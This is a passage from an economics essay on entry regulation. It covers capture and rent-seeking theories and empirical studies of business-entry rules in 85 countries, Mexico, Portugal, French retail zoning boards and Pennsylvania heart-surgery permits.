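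A critical essay in ProMarket calls this evidence crude, with only the most basic regressions and no robustness checks, and notes that Stigler claimed just a "modicum" of support. Soon after Stigler's article appeared, Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. The influence of Stigler's article rests much more on its reasoning than on its two tests.

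### Politicians who answer to more than one group

Within a decade of Stigler's article, Congress had opened airlines and trucking to new competitors, which is hard to explain with a theory in which regulation always favours the industry. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, had already offered a more flexible version of the theory in 1976. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, attribute the change of view to the rise of powerful consumer groups and the regulatory experience of the 1970s.

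In Peltzman's model, a politician wants support from both firms and consumers. A higher price wins support from firms and loses it among consumers, so he raises the price only until a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. This price is normally between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so capture is partial.

In a simplified version of his model, applied to the running example, a politician chooses the number of firms and values each unit of profit at some multiple of a unit of consumer surplus. If he weighs them equally, he chooses four firms, as a planner would. If profit counts double, he chooses two, and welfare is 42.4, still above the 40.5 under free entry. He chooses a monopoly only if profit counts more than about 2.6 times as much as consumer surplus. Moderate bias towards the industry therefore doesn't make the cap worse than free entry, provided that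 nobody wastes resources on influencing him.

Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) explained where such weights might come from. Groups spend effort on political pressure, and the outcome depends on how efficiently each produces it, how many members each has, and how much waste the policy causes. When a subsidy causes more waste, its recipients press less for it and the taxpayers who fund it press harder against it. Becker concluded that competition between groups could lead governments both to correct market failures and to favour the powerful.

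In the example, going from nine firms to four removes enough waste that the industry gains 12 while consumers lose 8.5, so the industry has more reason to lobby for the change than consumers have to oppose it. When four firms become two, the industry gains another 8.2 but consumers lose another 9.8. If consumers could organise as well as firms, they would accept the first change, perhaps in return for compensation, and block the second.

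Consumers usually cannot organise as well as firms. There is also little evidence that groups respond to each other as Becker supposed. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied pressure over additions to the American endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits but showed no sign of adjusting their pressure to the other side's. This is a single case, very different from entry licensing, but it concerns the assumption that the optimistic conclusion depends on.

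Becker's theory also implies that a powerful group should prefer the least wasteful way of receiving transfers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Inefficient Redistribution* (2001), proposed a reason it might not. Farmers' future transfers depend on farmers remaining numerous enough to have political influence, so they may favour price subsidies, which keep people in farming, over a less wasteful payment that lets them leave. Licence holders may have a similar reason to prefer a permanent barrier to a one-off payment, because the barrier preserves a group of firms with an interest in defending it.

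### What the industry knows and the regulator does not

In Stigler's theory, an industry offers votes and money in exchange for favours. Laffont and Tirole put more weight on information. Their model has a regulated firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that wants to maximise welfare but depends on the agency for facts.

The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient. Congress sees the firm's final cost but cannot tell whether a high cost comes from inefficient technology or lack of effort. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, make less effort and still be paid enough to cover its costs, unless the agency finds out the truth. The agency sometimes obtains hard evidence of the firm's technology, which it can pass on or hide but cannot invent. The firm will pay the agency to hide proof that the technology is efficient.

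Firms can influence officials with cash bribes, though Laffont and Tirole thought these uncommon. An official may also favour a firm because he hopes for a later job in the industry or has friends there. The firm may also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or work through elected politicians who have influence over the agency.

The same problem can arise over entry. Suppose two firms already serve the market in the running example, and the legislature thinks each firm's fixed cost is probably 3.5 when it is really 1. Two licences would be best if the cost were 3.5, but the true cost justifies four. If an agency discovers the true figure and reports it, four firms will serve the market and the two incumbents will earn 6 between them. If it stays silent, they will earn 20.2. The incumbents would therefore pay up to 14.2 a year for the agency's silence, which costs society about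 1.6, so even a fairly honest agency would be strongly tempted. An understaffed agency might accept the firms' own figures without any payment, to save itself work.

Laffont and Tirole's finished article, published in 1991, differs from Becker's theory in two conclusions. An interest group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, so its power depends on more than its willingness to pay. Pressure from several groups can also add to the damage instead of cancelling out, because each group may want the agency to hide different information.

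Congress can respond by reducing what the groups have at stake. It can reimburse more of a regulated monopoly's costs and let the firm keep less of any saving, so that the firm gains less from hiding its efficiency. This also gives the firm less reason to cut costs, so it is worthwhile only if the risk of capture is serious. The model leaves out pressure on Congress itself, and Laffont and Tirole called the assumption of a benevolent Congress an oversimplification.

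### Officials who collect the toll

Other economists expect the rents to go to officials. On this view, officials require permits so that they can collect bribes, campaign contributions or political support in exchange for granting them. Simeon Djankov and co-authors, who compared entry rules across countries, called this the tollbooth view. Fred McChesney had argued in 1987 that a politician can also collect rents by threatening a harmful rule and accepting payment to drop it.

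An official who controls four licences in the example could demand close to 3 a year for each. The outcome would look like an auction, except that the proceeds would go to him instead of the public. Like a treasury seeking revenue, he would gain by selling fewer licences. He would also want to require permits in markets where free entry does no harm.

Stigler doubted that political parties could keep most of the benefits of regulation for themselves, because an industry could help another party win if one demanded too much. He expected a dominant party to demand more where it controlled entry into politics. His theory and the tollbooth view may therefore describe different places, with incumbent firms keeping more of the rent, and officials taking less, where politicians compete for office.

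Under a tollbooth system, where officials use entry rules to extract payments from firms, incumbents can earn little even when entry barriers are high. Modest profits would therefore not prove that the barriers serve the public.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Peltzman later judged that capture theory fit Stigler's two examples, trucking and occupational licensing. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he says the theory explained less well the "social regulation" that was spreading when Stigler wrote, perhaps most prominently environmental rules. Conversable Economist finds it plausible that the risk of capture grows over time when a government sets prices and conditions of entry. On that view, an entry cap is more exposed to capture than a safety licence.

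But firms can benefit from social regulation too, even when they did not start the campaign for it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers did because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

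The two groups need not meet or even know about each other, and each can make the other's preferred rule more likely to pass. People living downstream of a chemical plant might demand expensive filters for all plants, while the existing plants offer to support filters for new ones only. The compromise would prevent some of the river pollution while also keeping some competitors out of the industry.

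Incumbents' support for a rule is weak evidence of whether it is good. The Baptists could be right about drinking even though bootleggers profited, and a filter removes the same amount of pollution whatever its supporters wanted. Yandle's argument is more useful for predicting the form a rule will take. Sincere supporters care mainly that some rule passes, while firms care about exemptions, deadlines and who has to pay, so firms are likely to have the most influence over those details.

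### What the competition for rents costs

So far, rents have only moved between firms, consumers and officials. Gordon Tullock argued that the contest for them is itself a cost. His *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in a 2008 collection) began with the puzzle that studies kept finding very small costs from monopolies and tariffs. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* gives the example of Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States in the 1950s, which was about 0.1% of national output.

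Harberger counted only the sales that monopoly prices prevented as a loss, and treated the extra money that remaining customers paid as a transfer. Tullock objected that people will use up resources to receive such a transfer or to avoid paying it. In the usual analogy, theft transfers a radio from its owner to the thief, but the time the thief spends stealing it and the money the owner spends on a lock are losses to society.

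Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, turned this into a way to measure the cost of monopoly. He assumed that firms compete for monopolies until the expected profit from doing so is zero, and that the cost of competing does not rise as more firms do it. Under these assumptions, firms use up resources equal to the entire rent. With Harberger's figures, a price increase of about 6% makes the rent about thirty times the loss from prevented sales, so the estimated cost of monopoly rises from 0.1% of national output to 3.4%.

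Posner distrusted that figure because Harberger had measured monopoly by high rates of return, and firms that have spent the rent to obtain it will show normal returns. He preferred studies of price, and averaged several to estimate that regulation had raised American air fares by about 66%, which would make roughly 40% of each fare rent. In the published version, *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975), Posner called his estimates "highly tentative" but concluded that regulation probably costs society more than private monopoly does.

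In the running example, we can calculate how much rent-seeking would cancel the gain from the cap. The table covers the case where the government gives the licences away.

| Licences | Rents | Welfare gain over free entry | Share of rents at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 15.8 | 3.4 | 21% |
| 2 | 20.2 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 24.0 | −4.0 | None: welfare is already lower |

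With four licences, the cap does harm once firms and their opponents spend more than about 29% of the rents on the contest. With two licences, the limit is about 10%, because the rents are larger and the cap's benefit to society is smaller. With one licence, the cap does harm even if nobody spends anything on the contest.

Only resources that people use up count towards these limits. A lobbyist's working day counts, because she could have done something else with it. A payment that only makes a politician richer is a transfer and doesn't count, unless others spend resources competing for his job.

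If firms spend the whole rent, as Posner assumes, no cap could help in this market. Welfare would equal consumer surplus, which is 32 with four firms and 40.5 with nine. Free entry also uses up the profits, on extra set-up costs, but it gives consumers a lower price.

### Why firms seem to spend so little

The main objection is that nobody observes spending on this scale. Disclosed federal lobbying in the United States comes to a few billion dollars a year across all industries and subjects, far below 0.1% of national output. Half a century ago, Stigler put the cost of the oil quotas alone at $5 billion a year. Tullock raised this difficulty himself, and economists often call it the Tullock puzzle. If firms in the example spent 1% of their rents on lobbying, the cost would be 0.12 and the cap would keep nearly all of its benefit.

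Lobbying budgets leave out most of the favours that Stigler, Laffont and Tirole describe. Firms may also spend money on lawyers, public campaigns and studies that is not recorded as lobbying, and consumers or would-be entrants may spend money opposing them. But many favours are transfers, and a former regulator may do useful work in her new job. Hidden spending would have to be very large to close such a wide gap.

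A stronger reply is that firms can waste resources on qualifying for a licence without lobbying anyone. Suppose firms expect the government to close the market soon and hold a lottery for four licences among those that have already opened. Each winner will earn 4 before its fixed cost, so the four licences are worth 16. If the set-up cost cannot be recovered, up to sixteen firms will pay it to enter the lottery. If sixteen do, society pays for twelve more set-ups than it needs, and their cost uses up the whole rent. The cap then causes more duplication than the nine firms it was meant to replace. A government could avoid this by acting without warning, though new licensing laws usually involve years of public debate.

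Low spending may also mean that influence is cheap. Stigler noted that political parties compete to offer favours. Firms that cannot agree on who should pay may also each contribute little. If a small donation could reduce the number of licences from four to one, welfare would fall by 7.5. The break-even shares in the table measure the waste from the contest and do not include this loss.

Some firms spend little on lobbying because they expect to fail. A one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 12 is worth only 0.12, so a firm may spend little even when the prize is large if politicians usually refuse to grant it. Researchers cannot tell from lobbying totals alone whether spending is low for this reason or because influence is cheap.

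It therefore seems wrong to assume that firms generally spend the whole rent on lobbying, and lobbying costs alone would probably not cancel the gain from a well-chosen cap of four. The race to qualify and pressure over the number of licences seem more dangerous, and neither would show up clearly in lobbying records.

### Shrinking the prize

A government can reduce all of these incentives by charging for licences. A yearly fee of 2.13 would just compensate consumers and leave the four firms 3.5 in total, equal to the welfare gain. Even if the firms spent the entire 3.5 on lobbying, society would be no worse off than under free entry.

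An auction among identical firms leaves the winners no rent, so no firm gains by rushing to set up early. The two incumbents who would have paid 14.2 for an agency's silence would gain nothing from it, because they would have to bid away the extra profit. The auction therefore lowers the stakes, as in Laffont and Tirole's remedy, without weakening the firms' incentive to cut costs.

The protection is weaker when one firm has a cost advantage, since that firm keeps some rent after paying, or when incumbents bid to exclude a newcomer. Other groups may also lobby for a share of the 12 in revenue.

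The larger difficulty is getting such a charge adopted, because an industry with enough political influence to obtain a cap on entry may also be able to get its licences free. Stigler pointed out that a tariff on imported oil would have kept the profits for the treasury, whereas import quotas gave them to refiners. Domestic oil producers would have been equally content with a tariff, but politicians could not ignore the refiners.

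If the state does charge the full value, firms have no reason to campaign for the cap. Consumers have no reason to support it either unless they trust the state to return at least 8.5 of the 12 to them.

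## Cross-country studies of entry regulation

Researchers can test the theories of capture and of official toll-collecting because countries regulate entry very differently. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, worked out what the law required to open the same ordinary business in each of 85 countries in 1999, then compared the results with measures of corruption, product quality and type of government.

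### The same firm in 85 countries

The imaginary firm is a domestically owned limited liability company in the country's largest city. It rents its premises, has between 5 and 50 employees a month after opening, and starts with capital of ten times the country's income per head, or the legal minimum if that is higher. It doesn't trade abroad or sell goods that carry special taxes, such as alcohol and tobacco. It is exempt from all rules specific to its industry, including environmental ones.

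Djankov and colleagues measured how many procedures this firm's founder had to complete, how many business days they took and how much they cost. A procedure is any legally required step that involves someone outside the firm, such as a notary or a tax office. In Bulgaria, getting a registration certificate and paying for it at a designated bank count as two procedures. The time is the official minimum for a founder who knows all the rules in advance and completes steps simultaneously where possible. The cost includes fees, stamps and notary charges, but not bribes. The researchers took the figures mostly from official sources and checked them with government agencies and at least one local law firm per country.

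| Country | Procedures | Business days | Cost as % of income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| United States | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14 |
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 20 |
| Madagascar | 17 | 152 | 43 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 111 |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 | 463 |
| Average of all 85 | 10.5 | 47 | 47 |

A founder in New Zealand could do nearly everything online. A founder in France had to prove that he had no criminal record, get a certificate of his marital status from the city hall, publish a notice in an approved journal and inform the post office, among other things. The richest quarter of countries required an average of 6.8 procedures, and the rest required 11.8.

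The official figures may overstate the burden where founders can pay someone to speed up the process. In Georgia the 13 procedures took 69 business days and $375 in fees, but a legal advisory firm would complete them in three days for $610.

### Who seems to benefit

If entry procedures screen out bad firms, countries with more of them should have better products and less pollution. If they protect incumbents, those countries should have less competition and more profitable firms. If they exist so that officials can collect bribes, as the tollbooth view holds, those countries should have more corruption. Djankov and colleagues relied mainly on the number of procedures, because the theories make no clear prediction about official cost. A corrupt official might even want low fees, since fees go to the treasury and he would rather collect a larger bribe.

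"The Regulation of Entry" found no sign that the procedures required to start a business protected the public. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more procedures had fewer certificates of compliance with international quality standards, and about the same levels of water pollution and deaths from accidental poisoning. They also had larger unofficial economies, where firms avoid nearly all regulation. The paper's estimate implies that a country with twice as many procedures has an unofficial economy larger by about 4.5% of national output.

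The number of entry procedures is strongly linked to corruption. At the same income, a country with half as many procedures scores about 1.3 points better on a ten-point corruption index. Poor countries have more procedures than rich ones, and the link with corruption is more than twice as strong in the richer half of the sample. Both findings count against the defence that poor countries copied the rules from rich ones with good intentions and then failed to enforce them honestly.

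The evidence for capture by incumbents is much weaker. Business people in heavily regulated countries described competition as less intense, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for income. Publicly traded firms were no more profitable in those countries, although the profit figures were very crude. Djankov and colleagues concluded that the main beneficiaries appear to be politicians and bureaucrats. They add that politicians in many of these countries also run businesses, so officials who benefit from the rules may also own firms that the rules protect.

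Their article is therefore better evidence that entry rules can serve people in power than that industries acquire them.

### Which governments regulate most

Corruption could also be a side effect of rules that a country needs. If its markets fail badly and its courts are weak, corrupt screening may be better than none. Djankov and colleagues thought they could better separate the theories by looking at which governments regulate entry. They reasoned that a government answerable to its citizens would require more procedures if the procedures served citizens, and fewer if they served officials.

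Among countries with the same income, those with more limited and more representative governments required fewer entry procedures. This held for all six political measures except an index of political rights. Moving from the least to the most autocratic end of a ten-point scale is associated with about 70% more procedures.

A country's legal tradition predicts the number of procedures better than its politics does. Countries whose commercial law comes from France require about twice as many as countries with English law. Legal tradition and income together account for 63% of the variation between countries, compared with at most 34% for income and any one political measure. Democratic France and Italy required 15 and 16 procedures, while Zimbabwe required 5 and Zambia 6. Djankov and colleagues accept that the effect of legal tradition doesn't favour either theory, because countries with French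 law might be more willing to correct market failures.

The test also makes the debatable assumption that an elected government that wants to protect consumers will require more procedures before a firm opens. It might instead inspect firms after they open, or rely on courts and newspapers. Djankov and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for press freedom and the quality of the courts, and still found that heavier entry regulation was not associated with better outcomes. They also found that countries with many entry procedures tend to regulate employment heavily, so countries with light entry rules don't seem to compensate with heavier rules later, at least for employment.

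### What the comparison leaves open

These correlations are weak evidence of cause and effect. At the same income, a country with twice as many procedures has about twice as many deaths from intestinal infections. The procedures can't plausibly cause that many deaths, so countries with heavy entry rules must differ in other ways, such as how well the state provides clean water. Those differences could also explain much of the link with corruption. Corrupt officials may add procedures, procedures may create chances for bribery, or a badly run state may produce both the procedures and the corruption.

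The study also covers almost no safety licences. Of the 10.5 procedures in the average country, only about 0.5 concerned health, safety or the environment, because the study used an imaginary firm with no industry-specific rules to meet. The finding that more procedures don't reduce pollution is therefore mainly about dealings with company registers, tax offices and notaries. It doesn't show whether licensing chemical plants reduces river pollution.

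"The Regulation of Entry" does not test an entry cap, because a founder in any of the 85 countries could register by completing the steps, however many firms were already in the market. The burden is closer to an entry fee, but only about half of the official cost goes to the government. The rest pays for things like notaries and forms, and the official cost does not include the founder's time.

That difference makes slow registration a poor remedy even in a market with too many firms. In the example from the earlier sections, a yearly fee of just over 1.78 per firm reduces the number of firms from nine to four and raises welfare from 40.5 to 44. Suppose paperwork costing the same amount keeps the fifth firm out instead. If all of that cost is wasted, the four remaining firms waste 7.1 between them and welfare falls to 36.9. If half is wasted, welfare is 40.4, which is no better than with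 nine firms.

### Mexico's one-stop offices

Studies of reforms within one country avoid some of these problems, because all firms face the same courts, tax system and national government. In March 2002 the Mexican government began a programme called SARE, which set up one-stop registration offices in municipalities willing to run them. Municipal registration time fell from about 30 days to at most 2, and firms could postpone health and social security inspections for three months.

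The programme applied to small firms in up to 685 industries that officials considered low-risk, such as furniture making and video rental. Officials excluded businesses such as bars, hospitals and makers of rubber products because they did not want to reduce oversight where accidents or health hazards were likely. Evidence from the programme therefore concerns the cost of registering low-risk businesses.

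Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, followed new firms through monthly social security records from 1998 to March 2006, by which time 93 municipalities had joined the programme. A simple comparison between municipalities that had joined and those that had not yet joined was misleading, apparently because the early joiners were suffering more from an economic slowdown that came from the United States. The comparison showed firm creation falling by about 4% in eligible industries after the offices opened, but by about 8% in industries the programme did not cover.

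Kaplan and colleagues therefore measured how much the gap in new firms between eligible and ineligible industries in the same municipality changed when an office opened, and compared this with the change in municipalities that joined later. A local slump that hit both groups of industries equally would cancel out. They found about 4.7% more new firms a month in eligible industries, or 2.5 extra firms in an average municipality. With other comparison groups, the estimate ranged from about 4% to 9%.

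Two further results suggest that the programme caused the increase. Kaplan and colleagues found no effect on new firms with more than ten employees or on hiring by existing firms, neither of which the programme targeted. They also found no clear upward trend before the offices opened.

The increase lasted only about 15 months, and new firms in eligible industries were 20% less likely to close than before the reform. Both facts would make sense if many of the "new" firms had been trading informally for years and registered because it was now easy, although Kaplan and colleagues could not observe this directly. Even on generous assumptions, the programme created about 42,000 formal jobs, equal to 0.2% of informal employees in the municipalities they studied.

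### Why the Mexican estimates differ

The economist Miriam Bruhn studied the same programme in another 2011 article and estimated an increase of about 5% in the total number of registered businesses. Kaplan and colleagues' 5% is instead an increase in the number of new businesses registered each month. In a town with 1,000 registered firms and 10 new ones a month, Bruhn's estimate would mean 50 extra firms, while Kaplan and colleagues' would mean one extra firm every two months.

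Kaplan and colleagues calculate that Bruhn's estimate implies 251 extra firms per municipality per quarter, while theirs implies 9 to 15. They attribute the difference mainly to her data. Bruhn used household employment surveys, which don't directly record whether a business is registered. She counted a business as registered if its owner gave a name for it. The interviewers' manual specifies the name under which the business registered, but an owner might give an unregistered name without knowing this, or to avoid admitting that the business is informal. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that workers who lost their jobs in the slowdown opened small stalls with names, and that the survey recorded these as new registered firms.

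They also compared her result with the programme's own records. If the effect she found had continued at the same rate until July 2006, the programme would have created about 79,800 firms in her 34 municipalities. The offices registered only 75,168 there, including every firm that would have opened anyway. This casts doubt on her estimate, but the comparison assumes a steady effect. If most of the extra firms came early, Bruhn's total of 30,678 would fit within the records, although it would still mean the programme caused at least 40% of all registrations.

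Kaplan and colleagues' data also have a gap, because social security records leave out firms with no registered employees. They estimate that the records may miss up to 45% of firms registered with the tax authority. If those firms responded in the same way, their figure would rise to 6.8%. The programme was meant for very small businesses, so the missing firms may have responded more strongly. Their estimate still seems the more reliable for firms that employ people formally, but it is less certain for people who work alone.

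The disagreement matters for judging who gained from the old rules. Bruhn found that incumbents' profits fell by 3.2% and prices by 0.6%, as one would expect if slow registration had protected existing businesses. Kaplan and colleagues think these changes are far too large for such a small programme and attribute them to the slowdown. If they are right, there is little evidence from Mexico that incumbents earned much rent from the paperwork.

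It is also unclear how much society gained from the additional firms. Kaplan and colleagues put the value added by new firms at about 35 million pesos, against programme costs of 6 million, but note that a proper calculation would deduct business stealing, on which they had no data. In a Mexican survey of small firms, 49% of owners said their main problem was strong competition or a lack of customers, and only 1% named government authorities. The survey covered only firms that had managed to open, so it leaves out anyone the procedures had deterred. Still, where customers are scarce, a new firm such as a video shop may mostly take them from existing competitors.

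### Portugal and the firms at the margin

Portugal's reform was larger. In 2005 the government began opening "On the Spot Firm" offices, where a founder could incorporate a company in as little as an hour instead of several months. Fees fell from about €2,000 to less than €400. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, used the fact that the offices opened at different times in different counties. Their data cover firms founded between 2000 and 2008 and describe each firm's founders and employees.

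One study found that an entry reform increased start-ups by about 17% in the short run and created about seven jobs a month per 100,000 inhabitants. Nationally, this came to roughly 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs over two years, which the researchers call modest but not negligible.

The percentage for Portugal is well above Kaplan and colleagues' estimate for Mexico. One likely reason is that the Portuguese reform cut fees sharply as well as delays, while Mexican founders still had to complete other procedures outside the one-stop offices. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger effect where those other procedures cost less.

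Branstetter and colleagues use a simple model to explain which firms a reform would attract. People differ in their ability to run a business, and each chooses between earning a wage and starting a firm at a fixed cost. Founders learn how well their firm does only after opening it, and can close it after the first period if it does poorly. Very able people will start a firm even if the fixed cost is high. Lowering the cost brings in people whose ability was just too low to make starting a firm worthwhile before, and their firms employ fewer workers and are more likely to close.

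The data from Portugal fit the model well. The extra firms were small and mostly in farming, construction and retail. Their founders tended to be older and less educated than other founders, and were more often women. The firms were less likely to survive their first two years, and there is some evidence that they were less productive and paid lower wages. The survival result is the opposite of the one in Mexico, which would make sense if Portugal's reform attracted new businesses while Mexico's mainly led existing ones to register.

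Portugal's old procedures had therefore screened entrants to some extent, as an entry fee would. This weakens the argument that registration costs shut out the most efficient rivals, though an entry cap could still do so. The result doesn't mean that Portugal was better off with the old rules. In the model, everyone deterred by the cost would have expected to gain by opening a firm, and new firms don't gain by taking business from existing ones.

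### What became of the data

The World Bank helped pay for the 1999 data and went on to collect similar figures for its Doing Business series. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, the project began in 2002 and published its first report, covering 133 economies, in 2003. Its last report, in 2019, covered 190. Governments followed the rankings. After its reform, Portugal rose from 113th of 155 countries to 33rd, and the Bank named it the top reformer of business entry for 2005/2006.

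The Bank later found irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions' figures for four countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. In 2021 it scrapped the rankings, which Lawder calls "scandal-plagued" in the Reuters report *World Bank launches new business climate survey*.

The findings of Djankov and colleagues don't depend on the disputed figures, because their data are from 1999 and were published before the first Doing Business report. The Mexican and Portuguese estimates come from social security records, household surveys and employer records, so the irregularities don't affect them either. Other research may be affected. Branstetter and colleagues counted nearly 200 academic articles that had used the 1999 data or the Bank's later versions, and any study that relies on the last few editions of Doing Business needs checking.

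The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, which began in 2024 with 50 economies. The latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, came out on 29 December 2025. On its web page *Business Ready 2025*, the Bank describes this as an interim edition with data on 101 economies and says a full edition will follow in 2026.

Business Ready assesses the quality of regulation and public services as well as how efficiently they work in practice, and its stated concerns include workers, consumers and the natural environment. That could help distinguish useful checks from pointless ones, which a count of procedures can't do. Much of the efficiency data comes from surveys of firms, but the Bank makes an exception for business entry because firms don't go through it regularly. Its figures on registration may therefore still miss some of the difference between official requirements and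 what founders do, as the 1999 figures did in Georgia.

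## Industries where entry was limited or freed: prices, jobs and duplicated costs

Registration paperwork slows founders down, but anyone who completes it can open a firm. In some industries, officials can also reject a new firm because they think the market already has enough. Economists have studied these rules by comparing strict places with lenient ones, or the same industry before and after a reform. They have also studied estate agency, a trade almost anyone can enter, to see what happens when entry is not limited.

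### French shopkeepers and the supermarkets

Until the end of 1973, opening a large store in France required only a building permit. That December, parliament passed the Loi Royer, a law meant to protect small shopkeepers from the spread of large stores. From 1974, a new store of more than 1,500 square metres (1,000 in towns of under 40,000 people) also needed the approval of a local zoning board. Each of the 95 départements, the administrative districts of mainland France, had a board of twenty members: nine local politicians, nine representatives of shopkeepers and craftsmen, and two representatives of consumers. If everyone voted, it took eleven votes to reject a store, so united shopkeepers needed the votes of only two politicians. The boards approved about 40% of applications.

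Bertrand and Kramarz (2002), in *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?*, estimated the boards' effect on retail employment from more than 16,000 of these applications. The strictest boards approved about 10% of applications on average and the most lenient about 70%. Most other economic policy is national, so a rise in the minimum wage, for example, affects every département in the same year, which makes it easier to separate the boards' effect from other influences. Bertrand and Kramarz allowed four years for construction, then checked whether retail employment grew faster where boards had approved more floor space, given how much developers had applied for.

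Approving 10% more store space raised retail employment by about 0.8%. Hotels and restaurants hire similar low-paid workers but did not need the boards' permission, and employment there showed no effect. Approvals in the following year also did not predict employment in the current one, which makes it less likely that the boards were simply responding to growth.

The number of applications is an imperfect guide to how many stores would have opened if entry were free. A developer may not apply to a hostile board, and if a board rejects one supermarket, three others may apply for the same opportunity. Boards might also approve more stores when they expect local shopping to grow. To deal with these problems, Bertrand and Kramarz used past election results. Small shopkeepers in France tend to vote for the mainstream right, so right-wing politicians have more reason to refuse a supermarket. Using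 only the differences in approvals that election results could explain, they found effects on jobs 50% to 100% larger than in their earlier estimates. Socialist votes predicted more approvals fairly clearly, but the estimate for right-wing votes on their own was too imprecise to mean much.

The number of jobs lost because of the law depends on how many stores would have opened without it. If each town that had turned down its last applicants had gained one more food store, employment in food shops would have been about 3% higher. Replacing a département's fairly strict board (30% approval) with a fairly lenient one (50%) would have raised retail employment there by about 7%. If every rejected application had become a store, retail employment would have been 15% higher.

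Stricter boards were also associated with higher food prices and greater market concentration among the largest chains. Bertrand and Kramarz estimate that the same move from 30% to 50% approval would lower food prices by only about 1%. Their price data cover just 1994 to 1998.

The chains may have gained more from the law than the small shops it was meant to protect. Representatives of local supermarkets also sat on the boards, and officials told Bertrand and Kramarz that existing stores used their influence to keep out competing chains. In the applications data, a food store was about 5% less likely to win approval if a different brand already had an approved store in the same town. The five largest chains raised their share of French food sales from 42% to 52% between 1988 and 1996, but the share of the top five in Britain rose just as much, so the French increase alone is not evidence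 against the boards. In the 1980s developers also often paid for a new road or a municipal swimming pool to improve an application's chances, which resembles the tollbooth view except that some of the benefit went to the town.

These results are good evidence that the boards protected incumbents. They are much weaker evidence that France had too few large stores, because the new jobs are a clear gain only if the people who took them would otherwise have been unemployed. That was plausible in France at the time, but Bertrand and Kramarz found no statistically significant effect on total employment, so they could not tell how many of the jobs were new to the département. They also did not estimate what the extra stores would have cost to build. The clearest gain from freer entry is therefore the modest fall in prices.

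### Heart surgery after Pennsylvania dropped its permits

In the 1970s, encouraged by the federal government, American states began to require hospitals to get a "certificate of need" before investing in expensive technology. Officials feared a "medical arms race", in which competing hospitals buy too much equipment and then provide too much treatment to pay for it. This is an excess entry argument, and it is stronger in medicine because insured patients rarely pay the full price of their care.

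Pennsylvania repealed its permit law in December 1996. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, studied what followed in coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from the leg or chest to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. By 2003, 23 hospitals had started offering the operation and 3 had stopped, raising the total from 43 to 63. A comparison with growth in New York and New Jersey, which kept their permit laws, suggests that between 10 and 16 of the new programmes opened because of the repeal.

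Patients did not have more bypass operations as a result. The rate per head followed the same trend as in New York and New Jersey. Within Pennsylvania, each operation at a new programme was associated with 1.72 fewer at older programmes in the same area, perhaps because some older hospitals switched to angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening an artery. The entrants, which had each spent $12 million to $14 million to set up, had therefore taken their business from rivals. Competition could also do little to lower prices, because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered 54% of the operations and set its own rates. On these facts alone, the new programmes look almost entirely wasteful.

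Cutler and colleagues found a benefit of entry that the standard theory leaves out because it treats firms' inputs as plentiful and identical, while surgeons are scarce and differ in skill. In 1994 and 1995, the death rate among patients of the worst fifth of Pennsylvania's bypass surgeons was 2.5 times the rate for the best fifth. A hospital that wants more of an excellent surgeon's time has to offer better terms, such as first choice of operating rooms. When only a few hospitals offer the operation, each has a reason not to compete hard for the best surgeons, because doing so raises what it must offer them. A new hospital has little to lose by bidding for them.

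The data broadly fit this explanation. In areas where new programmes performed up to 10% of operations, surgeons in the top tenth gained an average of 2.6 percentage points of market share relative to ordinary surgeons, a large shift given their average share of 4.9%. Cutler and colleagues estimate that about 11 more patients a year survived because of this shift.

Cutler and colleagues then compared those lives with the cost of the new programmes. A survivor lives about eight more years, in nine-tenths of full health, so the 11 people saved each year gain 79 years of healthy life. The new programmes cost between $120 million (ten at $12 million each) and $280 million (twenty at $14 million each). Spread over 15 years, the working life of an operating room, that is $101,000 to $236,000 per healthy year gained. Economists typically value a healthy year at $100,000 to $250,000, so they concluded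 that the repeal left welfare roughly unchanged.

Their calculation includes no interest on the money. Adding interest at 5% a year raises the cost per healthy year to between about $146,000 and $341,000, which makes the repeal look worse. But they also left out several benefits. They counted only deaths in hospital, ignored what the state saved by no longer running the permit system, and assigned the whole cost to bypass surgery, although hospitals needed a bypass programme as backup for most angioplasties. "Roughly neutral" still seems fair, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

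Some entrants probably did more good than others. In the main estimates, the shift towards the best surgeons faded once new programmes had more than 10% to 20% of an area's operations. The shift was also clear only where the new hospitals concentrated on bypass surgery. Ten of the 23 entrants seemed more interested in angioplasty, and their arrival had no measurable effect on which surgeons operated. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, however. The best number of programmes may therefore have been between 43 and 63.

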